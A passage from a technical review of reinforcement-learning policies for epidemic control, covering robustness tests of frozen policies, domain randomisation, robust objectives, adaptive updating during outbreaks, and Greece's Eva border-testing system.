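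- Du and colleagues, who trained agents for the 2022 outbreaks in Changchun and Shanghai, varied R0 from 7.5 to 8.5. The cut in transmission needed to stop growth is 87 per cent at one end and 88 per cent at the other, so even a frozen policy would hardly have to change.
- Luo and colleagues, who restricted movement in a simulated Shenzhen, varied R0 from 2.0 to 6.5. The cut needed rises from 50 to 85 per cent over that range. Their method kept infections below 0.324 per cent of the population at 6.5, which would be impressive for a policy frozen at 2.0 but much less so for an agent retrained at 6.5.

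Other entries in the same table concern the simulator alone. Ohi and colleagues, for example, varied population density to see how it affected contacts and epidemic growth. Such a test shows which inputs affect the simulated epidemic, but a policy's performance also depends on how the policy responds.

### A Covid-19 agent applied to polio and measles

Chen and Zilka (2025) extended their method to several diseases in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*. They used multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), which here gives the agent separate scores for infections, deaths and economic cost. The agent takes a desired combination of these outcomes as an input, so governments with different priorities can use the same trained network. The agent sets closures, quarantine and vaccination on scales from 0 to 10.

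Chen and Zilka trained the agent for Covid-19, then changed the simulator's transmission, recovery and death rates to represent polio, influenza and measles. The polio strategy had three times the economic impact of the Covid-19 strategy, and the influenza strategy had about half the impact of the Covid-19 strategy. They say the agent adapts to different preferences and "environment configurations" without retraining, but they do not say whether they retrained it for each disease.

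Whether the agent was frozen or retrained matters because the measures it chose for Covid-19 would be too weak for polio. With the printed parameters, Covid-19 has an R0 of about 1.4. When the agent balanced health against the economy, it kept every measure below strength 3. Closures and quarantine at strength 3 would bring Rt down to about 0.7 for Covid-19 but leave it at about 1.4 for polio. A frozen agent would have to respond to the faster spread by tightening its measures, whereas a retrained one would already have learned to use stricter measures for polio.

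The published strategies could help to settle this. The network observes how many people are susceptible, protected, infected, quarantined and dead, but not which disease is spreading. A frozen agent given the same counts and the same desired outcomes must therefore choose its first action in the same way for polio as for Covid-19. If the first actions differ by more than chance would explain, either the network or the desired outcomes changed.

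Chen and Zilka also raised the average number of daily contacts from 10 to 15 and 20, to represent crowded cities. Controlling the epidemic cost more than twice as much at 15 contacts and nearly three times as much at 20. When they held the economic cost at its original level, infections peaked at 4 times the baseline with 15 contacts and nearly 16 times with 20. Budgeting for the wrong contact rate could therefore allow a much higher peak in infections, but these results don't show whether the original agent would have spent more at the higher contact rates.

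For measles, Chen and Zilka set transmission at 4.5 times the Covid-19 rate and varied vaccination coverage in a community of 1,000 people. Outbreaks needed no further measures at 95 per cent coverage, which they present as independent support for the World Health Organization's recommended threshold. But extra measures became necessary only at 85 per cent coverage or below. Their published parameters imply an R0 of about 7.4 and a threshold near 87 per cent. Chen and Zilka did not calibrate the simulator to measles outbreaks, so the threshold follows from the transmission rate they assumed.

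### The AI Economist study

Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) provide a much clearer test of a frozen policy in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*. They used the AI Economist, a system developed at Salesforce for designing economic policy, to choose restrictions and subsidies for the United States during Covid-19.

Their simulator has a separate SIR model, with an added vaccinated group, for each of the 50 states and Washington, DC. Each of the 51 governments chooses one of ten levels of restriction and can change it at most once every 28 days. A federal agent sets direct payments of up to about $55 per person per day and revises them every 90 days. Higher payments reduce the economic damage of restrictions, so they can encourage states to be stricter.

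In the simulator, each state's transmission rate falls linearly as restrictions tighten, with a delay of 29 days, and unemployment depends on past changes in restrictions. Trott and colleagues fitted both relationships to data from 2020. When they replayed the real restrictions, the simulator explained 39 per cent of the variation in deaths between states and over time in 2020, and 35 per cent in the first four months of 2021. For unemployment, the figures were 80 and 54 per cent.

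The researchers combined deaths and economic output into a single welfare score. They chose the weights on health and the economy that made the real policies look best, then trained the agents to maximise welfare with those weights. This makes the comparison with real governments fairer than if the researchers had set the weights by their own judgement.

In the unchanged simulator, the learned policies raised federal welfare by 4.7 per cent compared with the policies actually used. They imposed stricter measures at the start and relaxed them sooner, which led to fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. They paid $35 billion in subsidies, compared with $630 billion in reality. Welfare rose in 33 of the 51 jurisdictions but not in the other 18, partly because those 18 lost subsidies.

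Trott and colleagues then froze the policies and introduced two calibration errors. They multiplied the effect of restrictions on transmission by factors from 0.85 to 1.15 and their effect on unemployment by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, testing a grid of combinations. The learned policies could still respond to the altered epidemic because it changed what they observed. The real policies, which served as the baseline, followed their historical dates in every run.

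Welfare fell under both the learned and the real policies when restrictions reduced transmission less or raised unemployment more, but it fell less under the learned policies. They kept their advantage across most of the combinations tested and lost it only when both effects were changed substantially.

The range for transmission was narrow, however. A measure meant to remove 60 per cent of transmission would remove between 51 and 69 per cent. If R0 is 2.5, Rt would then be between 1.23 and 0.78, so the epidemic could grow despite the measure. Real uncertainty can be far greater. The estimates Casella cites for European lockdowns range from 10 to 80 per cent around an average of 50, which corresponds to factors from 0.2 to 1.6 relative to that average.

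The abstract describes the policies as robust to infection rates that are "over or underestimated". But the test changed only how strongly restrictions reduce transmission, not how fast the disease spreads without them. It did not include the error in the opening example, where the disease spreads faster than expected.

The historical restrictions were also an easy baseline to beat in one respect, because they could not respond when the simulated epidemic differed from the real one. The learned policies could respond, as a tuned threshold rule could have. Trott and colleagues did not retrain agents for each combination either, so their results measure the gain over the historical restrictions but not the regret.

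Trott and colleagues chose a simple type of policy whose weights they could inspect. They found that it shifted strongly towards milder restrictions as time passed, whatever the state of the epidemic, and suggested that a user might want to reduce this dependence on time. A useful further test would be to delay the simulated vaccines by six months and check whether the frozen policy still relaxes restrictions on the original schedule.

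Trott and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and do not endorse using the policies in practice. Their test covers errors in two numbers in one set of equations. In every run, they still assumed that infections never cross state borders, that only one variant exists, and that a given level of restriction always has the same effect.

### Changing the equations

A frozen policy can pass every test that varies the simulator's parameters and still fail on a real outbreak because the simulator leaves out a process. The tester should therefore also run it in simulators with different equations, starting with small changes such as extra sub-states, households or age groups. Switching to an agent-based model is a larger change. Kompella and colleagues argue that the usual compartmental models are unsuitable when outcomes depend on differences between individuals.

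Before comparing results, the tester should match the new simulator's early growth rate to the old one's. Otherwise the policy might fail only because the disease spreads faster in the new simulator. The observations must match too. If the policy was trained on the total number of infectious people, the agent-based model has to count them in the same way.

Actions are harder to carry over, because an agent-based model has no single transmission rate to multiply by 0.4. The tester can close enough simulated workplaces and schools to cut transmission by 60 per cent at the start, which tests the policy while keeping the measure's assumed strength. Alternatively, the tester can simulate the closures the government plans and accept whatever reduction results, which also tests the assumed strength. Running both tests shows whether a failure comes from overestimating the measure's strength or from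 some other difference between the simulators.

*Sim2Signal* (2026) shows how to organise such a test for traffic-light control. It takes policies trained in one simulator, CityFlow, and runs them in another, SUMO, which represents the real city. It also varies how drivers follow one another in SUMO to represent light traffic, heavy traffic, rain and snow. For each setting, it reports the performance gap with direct transfer and after the best available correction. The gap depended more on congestion than on the size of the road network.

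Epidemic researchers do not seem to have published a comparable test in which a policy trained in a compartmental model runs frozen in an agent-based one. Wan and colleagues switched between SIR and SEIR models, but both are compartmental. A first attempt could run Rao's existing agents on the original grid, which would need few changes because they share their design with Ohi and colleagues' agent.

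Libin and colleagues suggest a related approach for detailed simulators that are too slow for training. The agent would train in a faster, learned approximation of the individual-based model. Testing the frozen policy in the original model would then show how much the approximation had reduced the policy's performance.

Chen and Zilka also had three types of simulator, but they compared each with recorded cases and kept only the best fit. Their agent-based model produced about 250 times as many cases as the United Kingdom recorded, and their SIR model about 480 times as many. Errors this large are more likely to come from the set-up than from a basic weakness of either type. In all six countries they tested, the SIR total was about 1.9 times the agent-based total, which is hard to explain if they had fitted each simulator to each country. Testing a policy in either version would have shown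 little about its real performance, so a second simulator needs its own checks against real data before it is used for testing.

### Assumptions that every simulator shares

Adding simulators does not help if they all share the same wrong assumption. Libin and colleagues, Trott and colleagues, and Chen and Zilka used different equations for different diseases and countries. In the first two simulators, people who recover can never catch the disease again. Chen and Zilka's lets a few protected people become infected, but protection never fades. A policy could pass in all three without being tested on a population that is losing its immunity.

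Suppose such a policy reopens once 60 per cent of people are immune to a disease with an R0 of 2.5, so that Rt is 1.0 after reopening. If immunity actually lasts a year on average, with exponentially distributed durations as in a compartmental model, the immune share falls to 51 per cent after 60 days unless new infections replace the lost immunity. Rt is then 1.23 and the epidemic grows again.

A tester can find these gaps with a table that has one row per assumption and one column per simulator. If a row has the same entry in every column, that assumption is untested. For the three studies above, one such row would be fatigue, since in all three a measure works as well the tenth time as the first. The tester can then add fatigue to one simulator, even as a rough guess, and run the frozen policy again. The table can include only assumptions that someone has thought of, so epidemiologists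 who did not build the simulators should help write it.

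## Training a policy on many possible outbreaks

A policy trained at an R0 of 2.5 may fail at 3.5. Retraining it at 3.5 would fix this, but the new policy would impose needless restrictions if R0 were 1.6. A builder who doesn't know the true value can train one policy on many simulated outbreaks with different parameters. The builder then has to decide what counts as a good result overall, because a policy that does well in one outbreak may do badly in another.

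### Choosing what to optimise

Suppose a government must choose one level of restrictions before it knows R0. Restrictions that remove 40, 60 or 75 per cent of transmission incur a loss of 1, 2 or 4 units, and the outbreak adds 10 more if Rt is still above 1. R0 is 1.6, 2.5 or 3.5, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

| Transmission removed | Cost if R0 is 1.6 | Cost if R0 is 2.5 | Cost if R0 is 3.5 | Expected cost |
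|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| 75% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The table below lists four common objectives. In it, C(p, w) is the average total cost of policy p in outbreak w, where w is a full set of simulator parameters. Reinforcement learning usually uses the return, or total reward, which here is the negative of the cost.

| Objective | What training minimises | Choice in the example |
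|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | C(p, w) for the single most likely w | 60% |
| Domain randomisation | The average of C(p, w) over outbreaks drawn from an assumed distribution | 60% |
| Robust control | The largest C(p, w) for any w in an assumed set | 75% |
| Tail average | The average of C(p, w) over the worst 5 per cent of outbreaks | 75% |

Domain randomisation changes the training loop only slightly. As *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes it for robots, the program draws new parameters at the start of each simulated run and then trains as usual. The agent's learned action values approximate an average over the whole range of parameters. According to the paper, the policy will be able to perform in the real system if that range covers the real parameters.

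The example shows that including an R0 of 3.5 in the training distribution isn't enough. That value is too rare to change which level does best on average, so the agent picks the 60 per cent level and fails whenever R0 is 3.5.

Robust control does not use the probabilities, so a single extreme outbreak can determine the policy. The tail average also depends on how rare that outbreak is. If an R0 of 3.5 had a probability of 0.5 per cent, the average over the worst 5 per cent of outbreaks would be 3 at the 60 per cent level and 4 at the 75 per cent level. The tail average would therefore favour 60 per cent, while robust control would still give 75. But the tail average takes more computing, because only 50 of every 1,000 simulated outbreaks count towards it.

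All of these choices depend on what the builder assumed about R0. If the probabilities were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the 60 per cent level would have an expected cost of 5, and domain randomisation would pick 75 per cent as well. The choice changes once an R0 of 3.5 has a probability above 0.2, and early outbreak data are rarely enough to tell whether it does.

Drawing R0 uniformly between 1.6 and 3.5 also makes an assumption about probabilities. It gives a 53 per cent chance that R0 is above 2.5, which raises the expected cost of the 60 per cent level to 7.3. The agent then picks the 75 per cent level, even though the range of R0 is the same as before.

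Robust control can fail in the opposite way when the set is too wide. Suppose the builder adds an R0 of 4.5, at which even the 75 per cent level leaves Rt at 1.13. Every level now fails in the worst case, with a total penalty of 11 at the 40 per cent level, 12 at 60 per cent and 14 at 75 per cent, so the worst-case rule picks the 40 per cent level. A reward that counted infections would reduce this problem, since stricter measures would still slow the outbreak. Minimising the largest regret also avoids the problem here. It picks the 75 per cent level, where the largest regret is 3, compared with 8 at 60 per cent and 9 at 40 per cent.

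### How memory helps

The government in the example chooses only once. If it could identify the outbreak immediately, it would use the lowest-cost level that works, and its average cost would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.9 instead of 3. A policy with memory can get close to this by using early data to infer which outbreak is happening.

A single case count doesn't help, because 1,000 new infections in a day could occur in any of the three outbreaks. The change in infections under a known measure does. With a latent period of three days and an infectious period of five, two weeks of steady growth or decline would multiply infections by these factors:

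| R0 | At the 60% level | At the 75% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.80 |

To use this difference, the policy needs its recent observations and actions, either as a list or in the internal state of a recurrent network. In training, infections nearly double at the 60 per cent level only in outbreaks where staying at that level leads to the extra cost of 10. The agent therefore learns to tighten restrictions when it observes that growth, without anyone programming the inference. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) describes this approach as meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns during training how to adapt to new tasks like those it trained on.

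Suppose restrictions last ten weeks, their cost accrues evenly, and the extra 10 applies only if infections are still growing after week two. A policy that starts at 60 per cent and switches to the right level after two weeks has an average cost of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.92. Starting at 75 per cent instead raises the cost to 2.32, which is still less than 3, and prevents infections from growing at all. The safer start becomes more attractive when reports are late. With a further ten-day delay, infections would triple before a policy that started at 60 per cent responded to an R0 of 3.5.

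A policy with memory can also draw the wrong inference if its training varied too little. Suppose R0 is 2.5, but every measure is 27 per cent weaker than expected. The 60 per cent level then removes only 44 per cent of transmission, so Rt is 1.4, the same as with an R0 of 3.5 and measures at full strength. A policy trained only on different values of R0 would infer the higher R0 and move to the 75 per cent level, which removes only 55 per cent of transmission and leaves Rt at 1.13. If training had also varied the strength of the measures, the policy could have learned to check whether the tighter level worked.

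Some evidence from simulated epidemics suggests that past observations are useful. In *Graph World Models for Constrained Epidemic Policy Planning*, Su, Shelim and colleagues (2026) built a planner that estimates hidden infections in each of five regions from late and noisy reports. They compared several ways of predicting weekly hospital admissions. A linear model that used only the previous week had a typical error of 0.42 admissions per 100,000 people, compared with 0.31 for a recurrent network. The network could also represent non-linear effects, so its memory of earlier weeks may not explain the whole improvement.

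The full model, which added travel between regions, reduced the error to 0.22, but it predicted too many admissions under weak restrictions and too few under strong ones. It therefore exaggerated the benefit of restrictions, and a planner that relies on it may restrict people more than necessary.

### How wide to make the range

The evidence on range width here comes from other fields, and all of it comes from simulations.

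In drone control, *GzDRL* (2026) compared a policy trained with fixed parameters with one trained while the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10 per cent. During training, the fixed-parameter policy scored 428 and the varied-parameter policy scored 398. In 1,000 tests with varied parameters, they averaged 440 and 643 respectively. The variation seems to have done the fixed-parameter policy little harm, so the other policy's lead may be partly due to a better training run as well as to robustness.

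A range of 10 per cent either side of the estimated R0 would be far too narrow for a new disease. For an R0 of 2.5, it would cover only 2.25 to 2.75, whereas the estimates that Morris and colleagues cite for Covid-19 run from 2 to 3.5.

In *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning*, Capuano, Peceli and Tiboni (2025) varied a property of a simulated laser that operators cannot measure precisely and estimate at about 2. They warn that too narrow a range gives the policy too little variety, while too wide a range makes it overly cautious and worsens its performance.

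They report that training on values from 1 to 3 gave worse results than training on values from 1.5 to 2.5, but their figures conflict. In one setting, 50 per cent of tests succeeded with the wider range, compared with 90 per cent with the narrower one. Yet average laser intensity in that setting was higher with the wider range. Success required 80 per cent of the maximum intensity, and all ten tests of the wider-range policy reached at least 83 per cent, so all ten should have counted as successes. The claim about wide ranges therefore needs better evidence.

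Capuano and colleagues also tried a method that widens the range during training for as long as the policy succeeds in at least half of its attempts. The range widened to the full extent permitted, from 1 to 3.5. In the hardest setting, the resulting policy succeeded in four of ten tests, and a similar policy trained on 1.5 to 2.5 succeeded in two of ten, which is a small difference for so few tests. In an epidemic simulator, the method could show how much variation one policy can handle, but researchers would still have to estimate the plausible range of R0 from data.

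A policy trained on a wider range of conditions may perform worse mainly because its tests are harder. In *Reinforcement learning for robust dynamic metabolic control*, Espinel-Ríos, Walser and Zhang (2025) trained policies to control an enzyme in simulated bacteria that produce fatty acids, varying the starting conditions and two reaction rates. They tested each policy at the uncertainty it had trained on, so policies trained with more uncertainty also faced harder tests. Output was 15 per cent lower with 25 per cent uncertainty than with none, but a constant enzyme setting that they did not retrain lost 14 per cent over the same range. Most of the 15 per cent loss therefore probably came from the harder tests, not from the policies becoming more cautious.

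To separate the two effects, a builder can train one policy on each of several parameter ranges, freeze them all, and run them on the same test outbreaks, including some outside the widest range. Comparing the wide-range policy with the narrower ones then shows how much performance, if any, its caution loses near the best estimate and how much it gains at the edges.

The parameters also have to vary together. In the earlier example of an outbreak that doubles every seven days, R0 is 1.95 if the latent period is three days and 2.4 if it is six. Drawing the two values independently can pair a three-day latent period with an R0 of 2.4, which gives a doubling time of five days, or a six-day period with an R0 of 1.95, which gives 9.6 days. The agent would then train on outbreaks that the data have already ruled out.

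Theory is of limited help with these choices. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of balancing a pole on a cart, reports that all known bounds on the sim-to-real gap under domain randomisation require a finite number of actions. A policy that chooses among four lockdown levels meets this condition, but one that uses continuous scales, as in the work of Mai and colleagues, does not.

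### Epidemic studies that vary the disease

Few epidemic studies vary the disease parameters when they train or choose a policy. Among studies from 2025 and 2026, only two appear to be clear cases.

Iannucci and colleagues replayed England's epidemic with two planners that averaged over 25 plausible sets of transmission rates in different ways. The threshold planner ran each candidate rule under all 25 sets and chose the single rule with the lowest average cost. The Q-learning planner learned a separate table of action values for each set, averaged the 25 tables and chose the action with the best average value.

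Averaging the tables can be too optimistic. Each table is calculated as if the planner will know the true rates from the next decision onwards and choose the best actions for them. In the ten-week example, this method would start at the 40 per cent level, with an apparent cost of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.72. That figure is right only if the government can tell after two weeks which outbreak it faces. If it can't, and stays at 40 per cent, the expected cost is 8. Iannucci and colleagues reduced this risk by re-estimating the rates every ten days, though intensive-care data take longer than that to reflect a change in transmission.

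*Robust Q-learning for mean-field control under Wasserstein uncertainty in common noise* (Laurière, Neufeld and Park, 2026) uses a worst-case objective in small SIS and SEIR models. In an SIS model, people who recover can catch the disease again. The transmission rate changes at random at every step. In the reference distribution, it is 0.5 with probability 0.1, 0.81 with probability 0.8 and 1.8 with probability 0.1. The agent maximises its expected reward under the worst distribution within a distance m of that reference. The distance is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves, so moving 10 per cent of the probability from 0.81 to 1.8 uses a distance of about 0.1.

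Laurière and colleagues then tested the policies with higher transmission than the reference. The moderate test raised the probability of the highest transmission rate from 10 to 55 per cent, and the severe test used that rate at every step. Rewards are negative, so a value closer to zero is better.

| Model and test | Reward with m = 0 | Reward with the best m reported | Best m reported |
|---|---|---|---|
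| SIS, moderate | −1.089 | −1.080 | 0.03 |
| SIS, severe | −1.175 | −1.138 | 0.75 |
| SEIR, moderate | −2.680 | −2.641 | 0.15 |
| SEIR, severe | −2.775 | −2.650 | 0.5 |

Planning for the worst case helped in all four tests, but only by 1 to 5 per cent. In the moderate SIS test, too much caution (m = 1) gave −1.098, slightly worse than no robustness. Measuring how far transmission had shifted would not have revealed the best m, because the distribution was 0.46 from the reference in both moderate tests. The differences are small and the models divide the population very coarsely, so the exact values of m should not guide a real policy.

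The random rates also represent a different kind of uncertainty from an unknown R0. Past rates don't help predict the next one, so a policy gains nothing by remembering them, and high and low rates partly cancel out over time. An R0 of 3.5, however, lasts for the whole outbreak. To prepare a policy for an unknown disease, a builder should therefore draw R0 once per simulated epidemic.

Other recent epidemic studies vary something other than R0. In *Optimizing Resource-Constrained Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions for Multi-Cluster Outbreak Control Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Peng and Perrault (2026) trained one policy to allocate tests at many different costs per test. That policy receives the cost as an input, whereas no authority can give a policy the true R0. Gaur and colleagues made orders and measurements uncertain. Guo and colleagues' PaCAR may be an earlier example of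 domain randomisation, if they drew R0 at random during training as well as testing.

The survey *Empowering Epidemic Response* (2026) groups its applications under four topics: resource allocation, the balance between lives and livelihoods, combinations of measures, and coordination between regions. It has no separate topic for training for robustness.

### Missing processes and several model types

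Varying a simulator's parameters cannot add a process that its equations leave out. Suppose a builder trains a policy on simulated epidemics in which a lockdown removes a constant share of transmission, drawn between 50 and 80 per cent for each epidemic. Real people tire of a lockdown, as in the earlier example, where it stops shrinking the epidemic in the third month. The share removed stays within the training range over that example's four months, but it falls during the epidemic, which never happens in training.

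In training, a lockdown that shrank the epidemic in its first month always kept shrinking it. A policy with memory could therefore learn to judge a lockdown's strength early and give little weight to later signs that the lockdown was failing. Drawing a new value for that strength each week would not fix this, because the values would vary around a constant average instead of declining over time. The agent has to train on some epidemics in which compliance fades.

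A builder can add such processes by training on several types of simulator. At the start of each training epidemic, the program picks a simulator at random and draws its parameters. The agent minimises either a weighted average of its costs across the simulators or its highest cost in any one of them.

Training on many possible outbreaks discourages policies that depend on a peculiarity of one simulator. For example, isolating people after three infectious days controlled the earlier outbreak only if infectious periods were exponentially distributed. An agent trained on both that version and the one with fixed infectious periods would learn that isolating people after three days may not be enough.

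Forecasting gives some indirect support for combining models, indirect because it concerns prediction rather than control. In the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, the combined models' predicted range contained about twice as many actual outcomes as a typical single model's.

Detailed simulators can make training much slower. Suppose training takes 100,000 epidemics and a compartmental model runs two per second. Training on that model alone would take about 14 hours. If 10 per cent of the epidemics came instead from an agent-based model that needed a minute for each, that share would take about seven days. A policy trained on several simulators can also use only the information that the simplest one can produce.

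The simulators' weights are a further assumption, and outbreak data may not show which simulator should get more weight. Using the worst case avoids choosing weights, but then a badly calibrated simulator, such as Chen and Zilka's agent-based model, can determine the policy. Each simulator should therefore match the available records before it is added to the training set.

Training on every available simulator would also leave none for an independent test. A builder with four simulators could train on three and run the frozen policy in the fourth, ideally one with a process the others lack. If the policy fails there and the builder adds that simulator to the training set, the next test will need a new simulator.

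## Using and updating a policy during a real outbreak

A builder has to guess the range of outbreaks to train on, but once a real outbreak begins, its data can narrow that range within weeks. A government can use them in a weekly cycle, often called adaptive management:

1. Re-estimate the simulator's parameters from all the reports received so far.
2. Recompute the policy in the updated simulator and look up this week's action.
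3. Write down a forecast of the next reports under that action.
4. Compare the reports with the forecast when they arrive, and switch to a fallback chosen in advance if the two diverge.

The earlier agent, which trained at an R0 of 2.5 and relies on a 60 per cent cut in transmission, would forecast steady infections. If R0 is actually 3.5, infections nearly double in two weeks, so the cycle raises its estimate of Rt under that measure from 1 to 1.4 and moves to the 75 per cent cut.

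Iannucci and colleagues' planners carried out the first two steps every ten days in their replay of England's epidemic. A policy with memory that was trained by domain randomisation adapts without recomputing, but only to the kinds of outbreak it was trained on.

Each update also produces an untested policy, because the results of testing a frozen policy apply only to that version. Testers should therefore run the whole update cycle, including the program that estimates the parameters, in simulators not used in training.

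### Updating during a simulated school outbreak

Merl, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *A Statistical Framework for the Adaptive Management of Epidemiological Interventions*, ran such a test on simulated influenza outbreaks in a British boarding school with 763 pupils. From the seventh time step, the authority can vaccinate up to 30 per cent of the remaining susceptible pupils at each step. It chooses what share to vaccinate and the number of remaining susceptible pupils at which to stop. Each infected pupil costs 1 unit per step and each dose costs 2 units.

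The planner begins with almost no information about the disease. At every step it draws 100 sets of parameters that are plausible given the counts so far, finds the best vaccination rule for each set, and adopts the rule that is best for the most sets. Merl and colleagues compared this with fixed rules, which keep the share vaccinated and the stopping point the same throughout.

| How the simulated disease spreads | Basis of the fixed rule | Mean cost with updating | Mean cost of the fixed rule |
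|---|---|---|---|
| As the planner's model assumes | True parameters | 1,665 | 1,652 |
| As the planner's model assumes | Imperfect estimates | 1,665 | 2,103 |
| Differently, with a hidden reservoir of infection | Planner's model, fitted to a complete epidemic | 2,091 | 2,085 |

When the planner had the right equations, updating cost less than 1 per cent more than knowing the true parameters from the start. The fixed rule based on imperfect estimates saved nothing compared with no vaccination, which cost 2,100 in the same outbreaks. The range of costs was also almost the same, so this rule probably vaccinated hardly anyone.

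The near-tie in the last row is much weaker evidence because Merl and colleagues computed the fixed rule from the same wrong model, so both approaches could be far from the best possible control. They don't report the cost of the best rule for the true process or of doing nothing. The result still shows that learning the parameters during the outbreak worked almost as well as fitting the same wrong model to a complete epidemic.

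All these tests gave the planner exact counts of susceptible, infected and recovered pupils at every step, which no health ministry would have.

Choosing the rule that is best in the most parameter sets can also be risky, because this method doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be. In the earlier example with three levels of restrictions, suppose R0 is 2.5 in 60 of the 100 parameter sets and 3.5 in the other 40. The 60 per cent level is best in the 60 sets where R0 is 2.5, but its average cost over all 100 is 6, compared with 4 for the 75 per cent level. Minimising the average cost over the 100 sets would avoid this mistake.

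### Updating lockdown decisions

Wan, Zhang and Song (2020), in *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control*, minimise that average. Their planner chooses each week among three levels of restrictions for a city, and they tested it with Covid-19 data from six Chinese cities. Its simulator is an SIR model with chance events and a separate transmission rate β for each level. The planner updates each rate with a simple formula:

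estimated β = (prior infections + new infections at this level)/(prior exposure + exposure at this level)

Exposure is the number of infectious people multiplied by the susceptible share of the population, summed over days. The prior values express the modeller's beliefs before the outbreak as imaginary data. For the middle level, Wan and colleagues used about 103 infections and an exposure of 2,000, based on SARS and an assumed 80 per cent cut in transmission. With their prior recovery rate, these values give an Rt of 0.63 before any real data arrive.

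Suppose the measure is weaker than that and Rt is really 1.2. If 200 people are infectious and almost everyone is susceptible, the estimate takes about 17 days to rise above 1. With 2,000 infectious people, it takes less than two days. Wan and colleagues found that the prior values had little effect in the long run, but the priors can delay the response to a small outbreak, which is when acting early would help most.

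The formula also gives old and new data the same weight. If a measure holds Rt at 0.8 until a variant raises it to 1.12, the estimate will be only 0.96 when the variant has contributed as much exposure as the old strain, and the planner would still treat the measure as sufficient. Giving older data less weight would correct the estimate faster but make it noisier.

For each city, the program finds several policies, each best for a different balance between infections and economic cost. It shows officials the forecast range for each policy, and they choose one. To check these forecasts, Wan and colleagues fitted the simulator to the first 12 days of data and predicted the next 108, using the measures the cities actually took. Most of the 99 per cent ranges contained the recorded cumulative case counts, although such counts are an easy test.

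The planning algorithm, as printed, draws new rates for every simulated day, so errors partly cancel out, as they did with Laurière and colleagues' random rates. If the growth rate is uncertain by 0.02 per day (one standard deviation), an error that lasts 28 days changes infections by a factor of 1.75, while errors redrawn daily change them by a factor of only 1.11. The resulting forecast ranges will be too narrow, and officials who use them to detect a failing model will get many false alarms.

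Wan and colleagues also tested their planner when its model had the wrong structure. They simulated the disease using an SEIR model with an average latent period of seven days, while the planner still used its SIR model, which has no latent period. They report that performance "slightly deteriorates" but generally remains better than that of fixed-threshold rules. They show the results only in a graph, so the size of the loss is unclear.

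Estimating a separate rate for each level probably helped. In the earlier outbreak with a six-day latent period, a model without a latent period wrongly predicts that halving transmission will stop the growth. Once the government tries the measure and infections keep growing, the same model can match that growth with an Rt of 1.09. This is below the true value of 1.2, but it is still above 1, which correctly indicates that the measure is too weak.

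Updating can therefore make up for a structural error in how the model represents measures a government has already tried. It helps much less when the planner recommends a measure for the first time, because the planner is relying on an assumed effect.

### Border testing in Greece

The best-documented use of reinforcement learning in a real epidemic avoided this problem by not using an epidemic simulator. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues) describes Eva, a system that decided which travellers to test for Covid-19 at all 40 points of entry to Greece from 6 August to 1 November 2020.

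Eva is a bandit algorithm, which means it chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and learns only about the options it tries. Each option was a type of traveller, and the payoff was finding an infected person before they mixed with others.

Travellers gave their country, region, age and sex on a form at least 24 hours before arrival. Eva grouped them into types, in practice by country and region only, and estimated the share infected in each type every day. Only about two in every 1,000 tests were positive, and some countries sent few people, so the estimates for small types drew partly on the results for other types.

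Eva then divided each port's tests among the types. Most went to types with a high estimated infection rate, and some went to types whose rate was uncertain. Without these exploratory tests, a country with a low estimate would receive few or no tests, and Eva could miss a sudden rise there. Results took 24 to 48 hours, so Eva accounted for the information expected from pending tests to avoid repeatedly testing the same uncertain group.

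The table shows how many asymptomatic infected travellers Eva found for each one that another method would have found with the same number of tests.

| Alternative method | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Testing by cases per person in the country of origin | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Testing by deaths per person | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Testing by share of tests positive | 1.25 | 1.14 |

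The advantage shrank in October because fewer people travelled and the ports could test a larger share of them. Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021), which carries a press release on the version published in *Nature*, gives the same peak-season figures.

Bastani and colleagues estimated these gains by reweighting Eva's own results, without a trial in which some ports tested at random. For example, suppose 10,000 travellers of each of two types arrive. Eva tests 4,000 of type A and finds 40 infections, and tests 1,000 of type B and finds two. Random testing would have used 2,500 tests on each type and found about 25 infections in A and five in B. Eva's total of 42 is 1.4 times the 30 expected from random testing.

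This method, off-policy evaluation, fails for lockdowns but works here because each test is a separate decision and Eva tested many travellers of each type. But it measures infections found at the border, not infections Eva prevented inside Greece.

### Why lockdowns give less feedback

In peak season, Eva tested roughly 7,000 households a day and had the results within two days. By contrast, a government that reviews a city's restrictions weekly makes about 15 decisions in the 108 days that Wan and colleagues simulated, and the effect of each decision takes weeks to appear in the data.

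Exploration is also much safer at a border. Testing a low-risk traveller wastes one swab, but reopening a city to learn whether its restrictions are necessary could start a new wave. Testing one traveller has almost no effect on who arrives the next day, whereas a lockdown changes the state of the epidemic for every later decision. An algorithm for lockdowns therefore needs a simulator to estimate the consequences of policies that would be too dangerous to try.

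A lockdown policy could still collect its own data, as Eva did. Bastani and colleagues tried to identify high-risk countries from published cases, deaths and testing figures, but did hardly better than chance when judged against Eva's own estimates. Published case counts most often lagged infections among travellers by nine days. At a growth rate of 0.1 per day, infections grow 2.5-fold in that time. Regularly testing a random sample of residents would give a lockdown policy more recent data than published case counts.

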